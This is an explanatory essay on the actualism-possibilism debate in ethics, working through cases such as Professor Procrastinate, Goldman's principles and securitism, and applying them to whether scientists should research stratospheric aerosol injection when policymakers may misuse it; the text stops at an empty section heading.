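# Actualism and possibilism about other people's wrongdoing: should researchers plan for policymakers' failures?

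## What is the disagreement, and how does it arise for research?

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in ethics about whether a person's own future failings change what she ought to do now. In the standard example, a graduate student is about to give a job talk, and someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review the paper beforehand. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else, receives mediocre comments and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes the review, the student gets no offer at all. Procrastinate is able to write it, but if she agreed, she would freely put the work off until it was too late.

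Actualists say she should not agree, because agreeing would in fact leave the student with nothing. Possibilists say she should, because agreeing is the first half of the best thing she can do, and only her own choices would stop her from doing the second half. Actualism is the view that whether an agent ought to do an act depends on what would in fact happen if she did it, including what she would freely do next. Possibilism is the view that an agent ought to do an act if it is part of the best course of action she could carry out, even if she would not carry out the rest.

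Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) published the original version of the case in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), and variants appear throughout the literature. The best known is Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's, from 1986. In Baker's retelling in *Knowing Yourself*, the professor's task is to review a friend's book, which other reviewers would fail to appreciate because the friend thinks clearly but writes murkily. Jackson and Pargetter side with the actualists and recommend "evaluating options in terms of what agents would do were they to adopt them", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

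Actualists and possibilists can agree on all the facts of the story. Both can grant that Procrastinate is free to write the review; as Baker puts it, the professor has a vice and not a compulsion. Both can also grant that if she agreed to write it, she would not do so. Philosophers call this kind of statement, about what an agent would freely do in given circumstances, a counterfactual of freedom. The two camps disagree about whether it bears on her obligations. Actualists think it does, while possibilists think that she can't cite her own future idleness as a reason, since it is up to her to prevent it.

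Both answers have uncomfortable implications. Timmerman and Cohen's *Actualism and possibilism*, a two-page introduction for general readers, illustrates them with the case of Brandi, whose friend Ellen has invited her to hear Ellen play at a bar. Brandi could go and be supportive, but if she went, she would be irritated by the mediocre music and hurt Ellen's feelings. Actualism implies that Brandi has no obligation to go and be nice, simply because she is disposed to be mean. Possibilism implies that she ought to go, even though her going would lead to the worst outcome open to her.

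### Solar geoengineering

A dispute in climate policy seems to have the same structure. Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight, or letting more heat escape, to cool the planet. Its most discussed form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which means releasing reflective particles, usually sulphur compounds, into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth temporarily in a similar way. The idea attracts interest partly because it looks cheap. Britta Clark's *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, cites estimates of 2 to 10 billion US dollars a year, compared with trillions a year for a global move to renewable energy.

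The Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), which uses another name for the same family of techniques, reports robust evidence that countries acting together could lower the average global temperature this way. On average, sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall would also ease. However, the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, and the oceans would go on acidifying. Rainfall patterns might get worse in some regions, and current models can't reliably predict which ones. The particles also fall out of the atmosphere quickly, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, possibly for many decades or even centuries. If the injections stopped, the climate would return within one to two decades to roughly where it would have been without them. After a long period of heavy cooling, this would mean very fast warming.

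People are considering solar geoengineering because mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) is behind schedule. The Royal Society cites a projection from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) that current policies would lead to a peak of about 3.1°C of warming this century. UNEP now expects the world to cross 1.5°C, the more ambitious target of the Paris Agreement, probably within a few years, according to Newcastle University's *UN report sets out path to return below 1.5°C* (2026). UNEP does not propose solar geoengineering as the remedy. Its report on overshooting the target does not discuss the subject, as the news site SRM360 noted, and according to the subtitle of a separate UNEP working paper from May 2026, scientific evidence does not support it as a viable climate solution.

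That subtitle drew objections from specialists whom SRM360 consulted for *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* (2026). Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, complained that it conflates the claim that the evidence is too thin to justify deployment with the claim that the evidence counts against the technology. The major assessments, he argued, support only the first claim. If he is right, there is still something for research to find out. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) treats the same working paper as support for the campaign's own position, which it says more than 600 academics share.

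For now, the choice is about research. Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that no programme large enough to cool the planet exists. One American startup, Make Sunsets, has sent up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" for them, but the US Environmental Protection Agency put the amount at about a tenth of a tonne. When Clark wrote, no scientist or policymaker she had encountered was arguing for deployment in the next few years. She uses "research" to mean work extensive enough to make deployment possible on a reasonable time scale, which goes well beyond running a few more climate models.

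The research now proposed is much larger than anything done so far. By Clark's count, funders worldwide gave just over 100 million dollars to the subject between 2008 and 2021. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, published in September 2026 by an organisation that wants the question settled, sets out three phases of work before any cooling begins, from a review of existing evidence to experiments on how particles spread through the stratosphere. Its estimates for those phases total between 370 million and 1.4 billion dollars. The next phase is "monitored cooling", so the plan runs from computer models to actual cooling. Someone deciding whether to fund the early work therefore has reason to ask who will be in charge of the later phases.

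Scientists disagree about how much is left to learn. Gruener (2026) introduces the roadmap in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* and writes that, after six decades, nobody can say whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly. But David Keith of the University of Chicago, one of the field's most prominent advocates, told a panel in September 2026 that 25 years of looking had turned up no fundamental problem, and that trusted assessment of the existing science was needed far more than new science (*Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026).

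But Keith was speaking of relatively small amounts of sunlight reflection, balanced between the two hemispheres, and he granted that there are legitimate concerns about governance. The Royal Society's favourable findings depend on much the same conditions. Injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift tropical rainfall with serious consequences, and a single country acting in its own interest might do that. So even on the optimistic reading of the science, how good SAI would be depends on how people would use it. The European Union is offering 35 million euros for research on detecting bad use, Mathur reports.

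### The parallel

Suppose that researchers must decide whether to develop SAI to the point where governments could deploy it. Governments could use the knowledge well, but the researchers have reason to think that governments would use it badly. The table compares their choice with Procrastinate's. The rows for no research and for misuse follow two scenarios that Clark describes, and the row for good use follows the conditions that Keith and the Royal Society attach to their findings.

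| Procrastinate | Researchers | What would follow | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | Research, used well | Governments run a modest, coordinated cooling programme and keep cutting emissions | Best |
| Declines | No research | Warming passes 1.5°C, probably by a wide margin; mitigation and adaptation fall short; no quick means of cooling exists | Second |
| Agrees and does not write it | Research, misused | Mitigation slows further; rich countries set the temperature to suit themselves; the risks of conflict and of a sudden stop increase | Worst |

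On a straightforward reading of the table, an actualist has a reason to tell the researchers to stop, since going ahead would in fact lead to the outcome in the bottom row. A possibilist has a reason to tell them to carry on, since research is part of the best available course of action and nobody is compelled to misuse the results.

The ranking is a contestable assumption. Clark does not say whether misused research would be worse than none, and her description of the choice shows why the answer isn't obvious. Research would make governments delay even more, but it would also give later decision-makers some ability to soften the consequences. If the softening outweighed the extra delay, the bottom two rows would swap places, and research would be better than no research however governments behaved. An actualist and a possibilist would then both recommend it. They would also agree on research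 if the prediction of misuse were wrong and governments used the results well. The two views therefore give different recommendations only where research would probably be misused and misused research would be worse than none.

### A different wrongdoer, and an uncertain one

There are two further reasons for caution about reading the table straight across.

Procrastinate herself would neglect the review, whereas in the research case the people who do the work are not the people who would misuse it. The difference matters because Procrastinate can get the top row by writing the review, but a chemist who studies how sulphate particles grow can't, by any choice of her own, make a foreign government keep cutting its emissions or balance its injections between the hemispheres. Baker treats it as uncontroversial that other people and their dispositions are part of the situation an agent faces,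 as physical objects are, but he finds it unclear whether her own will is part of it too. On that view, someone could be a strict possibilist about her own conduct and still treat a minister's predictable misconduct much as she treats the weather. The possibilist argument for research would then need an extra premise, that the relevant options include what researchers and policymakers could do together. Whether other people's wrongdoing should be treated like one's own is a separate question.

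The usual complaint against actualists is somewhat weaker when the expected wrongdoing is someone else's. When Procrastinate declines because she knows she would let the student down, she is using her own vice as an excuse. A chemist who declines to work on SAI because she expects ministers to abuse it is pointing to other people's vice, though she may be too pessimistic or may be giving up too soon.

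The other difficulty is uncertainty. In Procrastinate's story, it is certain that she will not write if she agrees to. Nearly all philosophers in this debate write as though there were a fact about what a person would do in any given situation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they do so for ease of exposition and could manage without this assumption. Nobody can be certain what governments will do. Reflective expects the longest phase of research before cooling to take 4 to 11 years alone, so many of the people who would decide how to use the results have probably not yet taken office.

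"Ought" has two relevant senses here. An agent's objective obligation depends on all the morally relevant facts, including those she doesn't know. Her evidence-relative obligation depends on what her evidence supports at the time. (Philosophers often call this a subjective obligation, but that term also covers what she ought to do given her actual beliefs, however badly founded.) The two obligations can differ. Suppose a first-rate job offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. Procrastinate has lately reformed, and her recent record supports a 90% chance that she would write this review if she agreed to, but she would in fact neglect it. An actualist should say that objectively she ought to decline, because agreeing would produce 0 and declining would produce 6. Relative to her evidence, she ought to agree, because a 90% chance of 10 is worth 9. If her record supported less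 than a 60% chance, her evidence would favour declining too.

A research council deciding on a grant this year is in the same position as that reformed Procrastinate. It doesn't know how governments would behave, so it has to act on what the evidence supports. Historians may later know what happened, but they will have seen the results of only one of the council's two options, so they will still have to guess at part of what it objectively ought to have done.

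Uncertainty does not necessarily remove the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the same issues arise for both kinds of obligation, and that Michael Zimmerman, a leading possibilist, has defended a version of the view in terms of expected value. On this version, Procrastinate may consider the chance that even excellent comments would fail to win the student the job, but she may not lower the value of agreeing because she will probably be lazy. An actualist would take both chances into account.

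In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman go further and reject the guarantee. They argue that a free choice requires an open future, so there is no truth in advance about what a person would freely do, only an objective probability that she will do it. They then make what she ought to do depend partly on those probabilities. If they are right, Procrastinate's story cannot stipulate what the professor would freely do, even though it concerns only one professor and one review. A research council would still have the harder job of estimating the probabilities, and it could get them badly wrong.

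## Do obligations depend on what an agent would do or on what she could do?

Take again the Professor Procrastinate who would certainly neglect the review if she agreed to write it, and let a first-rate job offer be worth 10, a second-rate offer 5 and no offer 0. Here are some plausible claims about her:

- She ought to agree and write the review, because that is worth 10 and nothing else she can do is worth as much.
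- If she ought to agree and write the review, then she ought to agree.
- She ought to decline, because agreeing would in fact lead to 0 and declining would lead to 5.

Together, the claims imply that she ought to agree and that she ought to decline, but she can't do both. Each of the main positions rejects a different claim.

### Castañeda's argument against utilitarianism

The puzzle is older than the names "actualism" and "possibilism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a short article from 1968, in which Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism is formally incoherent. He took utilitarians to believe that a person ought to do something if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than anything else open to her. He also assumed that "ought" distributes over conjunction: someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A, and ought to do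 B. In the notation of deontic logic (the logic of obligation), where O stands for "it is obligatory that", the principle is:

O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B)

It is hard to deny in everyday cases that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do on a warm morning is to open the window for air and shut the door to keep out noise. If he ought to do both, then surely he ought to open the window. But according to the utilitarian principle, he ought to open the window only if that is better than anything else he could do, including shutting the door. Likewise, he ought to shut the door only if that is better than opening the window, and the two acts can't each be better than the other.

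The argument isn't very threatening in this form. Lars Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, since the teacher can do both, and that only mutually exclusive acts should be compared. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal suggested attaching a time to each act, so that opening the window is compared only with other things the teacher could do at that moment. They also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best set of acts open to the agent. The Encyclopedia counts this as perhaps the earliest defence of possibilism, although neither used the word.

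Harold Zellner then found a kind of case in which specifying the times of the acts does not solve the problem. Cohen and Timmerman give an example in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Bill could agree to teach Ted's class next week and then teach it, which would be best. He could instead suggest George, an inferior instructor. But if Bill agreed, he would skip the class, which would be worst. Since agreeing and teaching is the best pair of acts, distribution implies that Bill ought to agree. Yet agreeing is not the best thing he can do today, because it would leave the students with no teacher. Bergström's reply doesn't help, because agreeing and suggesting George are alternatives available at the same time.

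Bill is in the same position as Procrastinate. Zellner rejected the utilitarian principle because it conflicts with the more general rule that if an agent ought to do A, and doing A entails doing B, then she ought to do B. Distribution follows from that rule, since doing both A and B entails doing each. But rejecting utilitarianism does not remove the difficulty, which arises in any moral theory that recognises some reason to bring about good results.

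### Goldman's step-by-step principle

In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, Goldman (1976) worked out one of the first versions of actualism, two years before she published the Procrastinate case. She starts with a teacher who has promised to give her class a list of paper topics on Wednesday but arrives without one. If "ought" implies "can", it is false on Wednesday that the teacher ought to hand out the list, because she no longer can. Yet she has clearly done something wrong. Goldman's solution is to date the obligation as well as the act. As of Tuesday night, the teacher ought to hand out the list on Wednesday, and she violates that obligation.

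Her main example is Jones, a faculty member deciding whether to go to the office or stay at home. At the office she could attend a meeting and cast the deciding vote for a language requirement that the college ought to adopt. That would be the best outcome. But because the notification system failed, Jones doesn't know that the requirement is on the agenda. If she went in, she would skip the meeting and talk to a student who seems to be feigning psychological problems to drop her course late. She would discourage him from seeking help he really needs, and he would have a breakdown. If she stayed at home, she would prepare her lectures, which is second best.

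Goldman tests a simple actualist principle on this case. Under it, Jones ought now to do a later act if its results would be better than those of the alternatives she would have at the time. Attending the meeting would have better results than talking to the student, so Jones ought to attend the meeting. Preparing lectures would have better results than doing the laundry, so she also ought to be at home preparing lectures. Goldman rejects the principle because Jones can't be in both places at once.

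Her replacement, which she calls G*, works forward one step at a time:

- **The act available now.** An agent ought at time t₁ to do an act at t₁ if and only if she is able to do it and the course of action that would follow it is better than the one that would follow any alternative.
- **Each later act.** If she ought at t₁ to do some act, then she also ought at t₁ to do the next act after it that would lead to the best continuation.

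Jones therefore ought to stay at home, do her research and write up her notes. She has no obligation to attend the meeting, because she could reach it only by going to the office, which is already ruled out. For Procrastinate, agreeing is worth 0 and declining 5 at the first step, so she ought to decline. She can write the review only after agreeing, so she has no obligation at this point to write it. If she agrees anyway, she then chooses between writing (10) and not writing (0), and from then on she ought to write.

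Goldman thus gives up the claim that Procrastinate ought to agree and write. She doesn't have to reject distribution, since it applies only when an agent ought to do the two acts together. In a footnote, though, she says the principle deserves "extreme scepticism". She also keeps a similar principle, that if an agent ought to do something later, the agent ought to do whatever is causally necessary for it beforehand.

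Jones would go wrong through ignorance, not vice, which makes it easier to accept that she ought to stay at home. Goldman means that she is objectively obligated to stay. Jones has no way of knowing that going in would be a disaster, and relative to her beliefs she may be right to go. Most of the resistance to actualism concerns cases like Procrastinate's, in which the agent's failure would be culpable.

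### Two obligations that cannot both be met

Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, keeps both of Procrastinate's apparent obligations. The value of an option is the value of what would happen if the agent took it, including whatever else she would do at the same time or later. What she ought to do depends on which options are compared. If the options are agreeing (value 0) and declining (value 5), she ought to decline. If they are agreeing and writing (value 10), agreeing and not writing (value 0), and declining (value 5), she ought to agree and write.

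Procrastinate can't fulfil both obligations. This looks fatal to actualism, especially as Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought. Their reply, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that Procrastinate can still avoid doing anything wrong. She ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she agreed, and whether she would write it is up to her. If she agrees and does write it, then it is false that she would have neglected it, so she never had an obligation to decline and has fulfilled every obligation she had.

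That answers the objection only if it is certain what Procrastinate would do. The post points out that the reply fails if she is merely very likely to neglect the review. Suppose her record gives a 10% chance that she would write it. Agreeing then has an expected value of 1, against 5 for declining, so she ought to decline. If she agrees anyway and writes the review, she was still unlikely to write it when she agreed, so she still had an obligation to decline and broke it. This is a serious limit because people rarely have more than likelihoods to go on. The post suggests dropping obligations to perform whole sequences, on the ground that nobody can perform a sequence for a reason. On this view, Procrastinate simply ought to decline, though it would be good if she failed to and then wrote the review. This is close to Goldman's position.

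Even in the certain case, Procrastinate may want to know which obligation to act on when the request arrives. Jackson and Pargetter can say that the obligation to agree and write overrides the obligation to decline, in the sense that she violates no obligation only if she agrees and writes. But she has to answer yes or no before she can write, and when those are her only two options, their theory implies that she ought to say no.

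The choice of options can also produce strange results. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in descending order of value. If he did not gamble, he would kill someone. If we compare only gambling with not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work, which would be better and would harm nobody. Jackson and Pargetter can correctly reply that he ought to go to work when all the options are compared. But then "he ought to gamble" is useless as guidance until someone says which options it leaves out.

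Their view also requires them to reject distribution, since they accept that Procrastinate ought to agree and write but deny that she ought to agree. Jackson also rejects the converse principle, agglomeration, by which someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. He has to, because otherwise Procrastinate would have an impossible obligation to agree, write and decline. Cariani, in *Consequence and Contrast in Deontic Semantics*, argues that no actualist logic can drop agglomeration without also losing the weaker principle that if Carla ought to run and ought to jump, then she ought to run or jump. That principle seems very hard to give up. Cariani finds a workable version of actualism that keeps it, but only by abandoning the challenge to agglomeration.

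The inconsistency refutes any theory that evaluates every act and sequence of acts by what would follow it, accepts distribution, and allows no conflicts between obligations. It doesn't refute actualism in general, because Goldman's version avoids the inconsistency.

### What possibilists say instead

Possibilists keep distribution and deny that Procrastinate ought to decline. Fred Feldman states the view in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A world is accessible to an agent if she could bring it about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Feldman's principle, an agent ought to see to it that *p* if and only if *p* happens in some accessible world and no accessible world without *p* is as good or better.

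Three worlds matter for Procrastinate. She agrees and writes the review in the world worth 10, doesn't agree in the world worth 5, and agrees but doesn't write it in the world worth 0. She ought to agree, because the only accessible world in which she doesn't is worse than the best world. She ought to write the review too, because both worlds in which she doesn't are worse than the best world. Distribution, the principle that if she ought to do A and B together then she ought to do A, also follows. Any world in which she doesn't do A is a world in which she doesn't do A and B together. So if every accessible world without the pair is worse than the best world with it, every accessible world without A is worse as well.

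Michael Zimmerman gives a simpler basic definition, on which an agent ought to do an act if she can do it and it belongs to the best set of acts she can perform from then until the last time she can act. In a 1996 book he also developed a version that ranks worlds by what he calls deontic value, so that people who don't think good consequences are all that matters could also accept possibilism.

| View | Ought she to agree? | Ought she to agree and write? | Treatment of distribution |
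|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's G* | No | No, but if she agrees, she then ought to write | No conflict in this case |
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Possibilism | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

Goldman explains the ability to do something later as a chain of abilities. Someone at her desk can buy a Coke five minutes from now because she can get up, will then be able to walk to the machine, and so on until she has the can. Procrastinate can write the review in the same sense, because she can agree to write it and will then be able to do so. In 1978 Goldman came to think this sense of ability was too generous for moral purposes, because a person could have it even if she would not do the later act no matter what she now wanted. Securitists, who hold that an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she can now secure, use a similarly strict notion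 of ability.

### The worst outcome and the unused plane ticket

Possibilism's answer to Procrastinate doesn't depend on how bad the neglected review would be, which is hard to accept. Even if that outcome were worth minus a million instead of 0, she still ought to agree, because the best available course is still worth 10 and still begins with agreeing. Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, gives the example of a man who could promise to help at a charity event but would not turn up. Even if his absence would close the charity and cause enormous harm, the possibilist still says that he ought to promise. Woodard finds it very hard to believe that whether he would help has no bearing on whether he should promise.

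Woodard gives possibilists a good reply. They can agree that the man's failure to turn up matters, and say this is because he ought to have turned up. He did wrong by breaking a promise he was right to make. Possibilists therefore aren't recommending disaster, since the man would cause it only by disobeying the rest of their recommendation.

Woodard tests the reply with a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. A traveller could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, which would be best for him, but if he bought the ticket he would not board. Ought he, for his own good, to buy it? It seems not, because he would be wasting his money. If predictable failures matter to prudence, it would be odd for them not to matter to morality. Goldman uses a similar case, in which a doctor recommends a diaphragm but the patient knows she sometimes won't bother to use it. She takes the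 Pill instead, which Goldman thinks is perfectly rational.

Possibilists can answer both kinds of case by distinguishing, as Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman do, what an agent ought to do unconditionally from what she ought to do given that she will fail in some other respect. The traveller unconditionally ought to buy the ticket and board, but given that he won't board, he ought not to buy it. Procrastinate unconditionally ought to agree, but given that she won't write the review, she ought to decline. These statements can all be true, and the conditional ones explain why the prospect of a closed charity or a wasted fare seems relevant. But the traveller at the ticket desk still has to either buy the ticket or not. Although he won't board, possibilists don't conclude that he unconditionally ought not to buy it, because he could board.

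So the worst-outcome objection and the plane-ticket case rest on intuitions that possibilists can resist. Zimmerman resists them in the prudential case too, and says that both cases depend on what a person can control. The Encyclopedia describes intuitions about prudential cases as mixed at best, after a long debate among theorists of rational choice over whether people should plan around their own later temptations.

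Woodard also has an argument that depends less on cases. Possibilists count an act's causal effects on almost everything except the agent's own later acts. For those, they consider only the best course of action that the act could be part of. Woodard thinks there might be reasons of both kinds, but he sees no justification for ignoring causal effects at exactly this point. This is a stronger objection than the plane ticket, because a possibilist can't dismiss it by reporting a different reaction.

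A possibilist can reply that Procrastinate's later acts are up to her in a way that most effects of her choices are not. Goldman holds that these later acts are not up to her *now*. Procrastinate can decide today to write the review next week, but she may change her mind, and today's decision cannot by itself make her write it. The possibilist thinks of control as something Procrastinate has over her life as a whole, while Goldman thinks of it as something she has at a moment. That difference explains more of the disagreement than their verdicts on particular cases do.

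Actualism can look incoherent to its critics because Procrastinate treats her later failure to write as settled when she decides whether to agree, but must treat it as open once she has agreed. Goldman replies that these are different decisions made at different times, so there is no contradiction. A driver deciding how to avoid a collision can treat it as settled that the other driver will swerve, even though the other driver still has to choose whether to swerve.

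### Does actualism excuse bad character?

The usual complaint against actualists is that they accept a person's vices as an excuse. Goldman tests this complaint on a teacher who has promised to return her students' papers on Wednesday. On Tuesday afternoon she can take home either the papers or a pile of books. If she took the papers, she would become discouraged by their poor quality, give up and watch television. If she took the books, she would spend a productive evening on research. G* implies that she ought to take the books.

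In reply, Goldman distinguishes what a person ought to do from her obligations in a stricter sense, which resemble duties. A security guard has a duty to check the back entrance at eleven, even on a night when he ought to be catching a burglar at the front. Similarly, the teacher still owes her students their papers. Goldman also argues that taking the books doesn't clear the teacher of the charge of weak character, because weakness is a disposition, and she would have watched television if she had taken the papers.

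She also denies that people may just accept their characters as they are. If something a person can do now would improve her later conduct, that improvement counts in its favour. Her example is a high-school student from a very conservative small town who is sceptical of the values she grew up with but can't change them just by deciding to. Going to a large liberal university would change them, and Goldman supposes that the student would act better for the rest of her life as a result, so she ought to go. G* treats a trait as fixed only while it is beyond the person's control.

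The hardest version of the objection is one in which the teacher would not grade the papers because she has already decided not to. It would be absurd if she could escape the obligation just by deciding not to do the work. Goldman's solution is to apply the principle to decisions as well as actions. The teacher ought to decide to grade the papers, then take them home and grade them, as long as deciding to do so would lead her to do it. If she has already decided not to grade them but can still change her mind, she ought to change it. She ought to take the books instead only if a new decision could no longer make any difference.

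This is a good answer to the charge that actualists accept any excuse, but the original discomfort remains because in some cases no present decision would help. If Procrastinate would neglect the review whatever she resolved today, then by Goldman's principle she does nothing wrong when she declines, while a reliable colleague in her position would have to do the work. Anyone who thinks that unreliable people should not have less demanding obligations will reject that result. An actualist will reply that the point is to get the student a job, not to do Procrastinate a favour. Jackson and Pargetter can soften the verdict by saying that she still violates her obligation to agree and write. Nobody has shown that either reaction is mistaken, so the objection has force but does not refute actualism.

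### The killer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the following case against all forms of actualism. A murderer could easily refrain from killing anyone, now or later. But if he killed nobody now, he would freely kill ten people later, and if he killed one person now, he would kill nobody later. The actualist has to say that he ought to kill one person now.

In an early version that Goldman discusses, a man is robbing an old woman's pawnshop when a family of six walks in. Unless he murders the woman at once, she will call for help, the family will respond, and he will murder all six. Goldman first replies that G* needs a theory of value to rank acts, and a theory could treat a murder committed now as infinitely worse than any committed later. In that case he ought not to kill the woman. Goldman admits that such a theory may seem artificial, and she doesn't rely on it. She accepts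 that he objectively ought to kill the woman, and suggests that people who recoil may be thinking of what he should do given what he knows. From his point of view, the murder now would be certain and the later ones only probable.

She then uses the case against her critics. She thinks few people would object to saying that he ought to knock the woman unconscious if that would prevent the six murders. But if his own future murders can count in favour of knocking her out, why can't they count in favour of killing her? A consistent possibilist can answer that he ought not to knock her out either, because he could put the weapon down and leave. But anyone who says that he ought to knock her out has already accepted that his future conduct affects what he ought to do now, and can deny that he ought to kill her only by appealing to something special about killing.

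The killer is also a problem for possibilists. If each death counts as −1, killing nobody is worth 0, killing one person now is worth −1 and killing ten people later is worth −10. The possibilist says that the murderer ought to kill nobody now, but if he complied he would go on to kill ten people, so the worst-outcome objection to possibilism applies here too. Either verdict can seem monstrous, the actualist's because it endorses a murder and the possibilist's because following it would lead to nine more deaths. Neither reaction settles which view is true. The case does show that actualists can't present their view as harmless realism about human weakness, because it sometimes endorses doing something terrible that the agent could avoid.

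### Apathetic Andy

Possibilists can also end up excusing bad character. The Encyclopedia's example comes from Timmerman and Swenson's *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*. Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that well-off people should give far more to charity. Tomorrow he could donate his spare income. He would donate if he read Singer, but if he played games, he would reinforce his selfishness and spend the money on more games. Playing and then donating would be just as good as reading and then donating, and these are his two best options.

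In this case the possibilist, rather than the actualist, permits Andy to stay selfish. The possibilist says that he may play video games tonight because playing is part of one of the best courses of action he could follow, even though he would not follow it. The actualist says that he ought to read Singer, because only reading would lead to the donation.

The example depends on an exact tie, but a small change makes it harder for possibilists. Andy finds philosophy tedious, so suppose that playing games and donating is worth 10, reading and donating 9, and playing without donating 2. Playing and donating is now the best option, so possibilists must say that Andy ought to play and that reading Singer would be wrong. Yet if he played, he wouldn't donate, and the outcome would be worth 2 instead of the 9 that reading would lead to.

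The possibilist can say that Andy ought to donate tomorrow in any case, and that he will do wrong when he keeps the money. Goldman gives the same kind of answer about her teacher, who was right to take the books but whose weakness still counts against her. If that answer is good enough for Andy, it seems good enough for the teacher. We therefore can't use the complaint about letting people off the hook to choose between the two views, since the actualist excuses Procrastinate from a job she would neglect, and the possibilist excuses Andy from the one evening's reading that would have made him do better.

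## Is there a defensible position between the two?

Goldman holds that Procrastinate may decline the request because, when she answers it, she cannot control whether she will be idle later. That reasoning covers only conduct that an agent cannot control at the time. In 1978 Goldman noticed that her principle, G*, went further than this, and she revised it.

### The driver in the tunnel

A driver is in a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt traffic, but she is going to do it anyway, and she is not going to speed up as she does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Goldman's case, her options run from best to worst as follows:

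1. Stay in lane and don't accelerate.
2. Change lanes and accelerate.
3. Change lanes and don't accelerate.
4. Stay in lane and accelerate, which would send her into the back of the truck.

Suppose we take her own conduct for granted when we advise her. She is going to change lanes, and given that, she should accelerate because it would be better than not accelerating. But she is also not going to accelerate, which makes it better to stay in her lane, so we should advise her to do that too. If she took both pieces of advice, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the truck.

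The mistake is treating as fixed something the driver is freely doing at that moment. Goldman concluded that we should compare complete descriptions of what an agent could do at a given moment, like the four on the list. The driver ought to take the first option, so she ought to stay in lane and she ought not to accelerate.

Portmore makes the same point in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* with a case involving malice. Dr Singh can cure a patient of a painful but non-fatal condition by injecting drug A with her right hand and drug B with her left. Either drug alone would kill him, and with neither he will be in pain for life. She is going to give him only A, because he once jilted her. If we hold fixed that she will not inject B, she ought not to inject A. Portmore thinks we should not assess her this way, because she controls her left hand as well as her right. His principle is that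 we should not hold fixed what an agent will do if she now has the same control over it as over the act we are assessing.

Dr Singh's two injections would happen at once, but the principle also applies to acts at different times. In *Actualism Has Control Issues* (2016), Cohen and Timmerman describe a sadistic doctor, Suzy, who can cure Sid completely with two injections of one drug, or partly with two injections of another. With any other combination, including no injections, he dies. Suzy isn't going to inject him at all. If she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second injection, but if she started the partial cure, she would finish it. Actualists say she ought to start the partial cure. They therefore disregard the fact that she isn't going to inject Sid at all, but count the fact that she wouldn't finish the complete cure. If she now has the same control over both injections,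 it is hard to see why only the second fact should excuse her.

An actualist can reply that Suzy has less control over the second injection, since it comes later and she will have to choose again before she gives it. That may often be true. But an actualist who says this concedes that control is what matters, and the reply doesn't excuse Suzy if she could guarantee both injections by deciding on them now.

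### Securitism

Goldman's revised principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels G+, includes this condition. Under G+, an agent ought now to carry out a complete course of action if and only if she is able now to carry it out and it is better than any other complete course she is able now to carry out. She is "able now" to do something later if she would do it, supposing she now wanted to. A complete course specifies everything she does at the first moment and extends as far into the future as her present intentions can.

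Philosophers call views of this kind securitist. A securable option is a course of action that the agent would complete if she now formed the right intention, and securitism is the view that she ought to do what belongs to the best course of action she can now secure. To apply it to Procrastinate:

1. List the intentions she could form today, including detailed ones such as agreeing today and writing the review on Friday.
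2. For each intention, ask what she would in fact go on to do if she formed it. A resolution that would fade by Friday leads to an agreement and no review.
3. The courses of action that come out of the second step are the securable ones. Find the best of them.
4. She ought to follow that course, and so she ought to do each thing it includes.

What she would freely do matters only at the second step. The fourth keeps the distribution principle, which Jackson and Pargetter had to give up.

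Under securitism, it matters why Procrastinate would neglect the review. A weak-willed professor would put the work off until it was too late, whatever she resolved today. A dishonest professor, if she agreed, would be making a false promise, having already decided to harm the student, but if she decided today to agree and write the review, she would write it. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, as before.

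| | Weak-willed professor | Dishonest professor |
|---|---|---|
| If she resolved today to agree and write | She would still neglect the review | She would write it |
| Best outcome she can secure today | 5 | 10 |
| Goldman's earlier G* | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Decline | Agree and write |
| Possibilism | Agree and write | Agree and write |

The dishonest professor's case shows what securitists gain over earlier actualists. On the securitist view, she can't cite her own malice as a reason to decline, since she could drop it today. Applying G* to decisions as well as actions would not block this sort of excuse, because "deciding to accept" covers both an honest decision and a dishonest one. Since the professor would make the dishonest one, G* would still count against deciding to accept.

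### How much is under her control?

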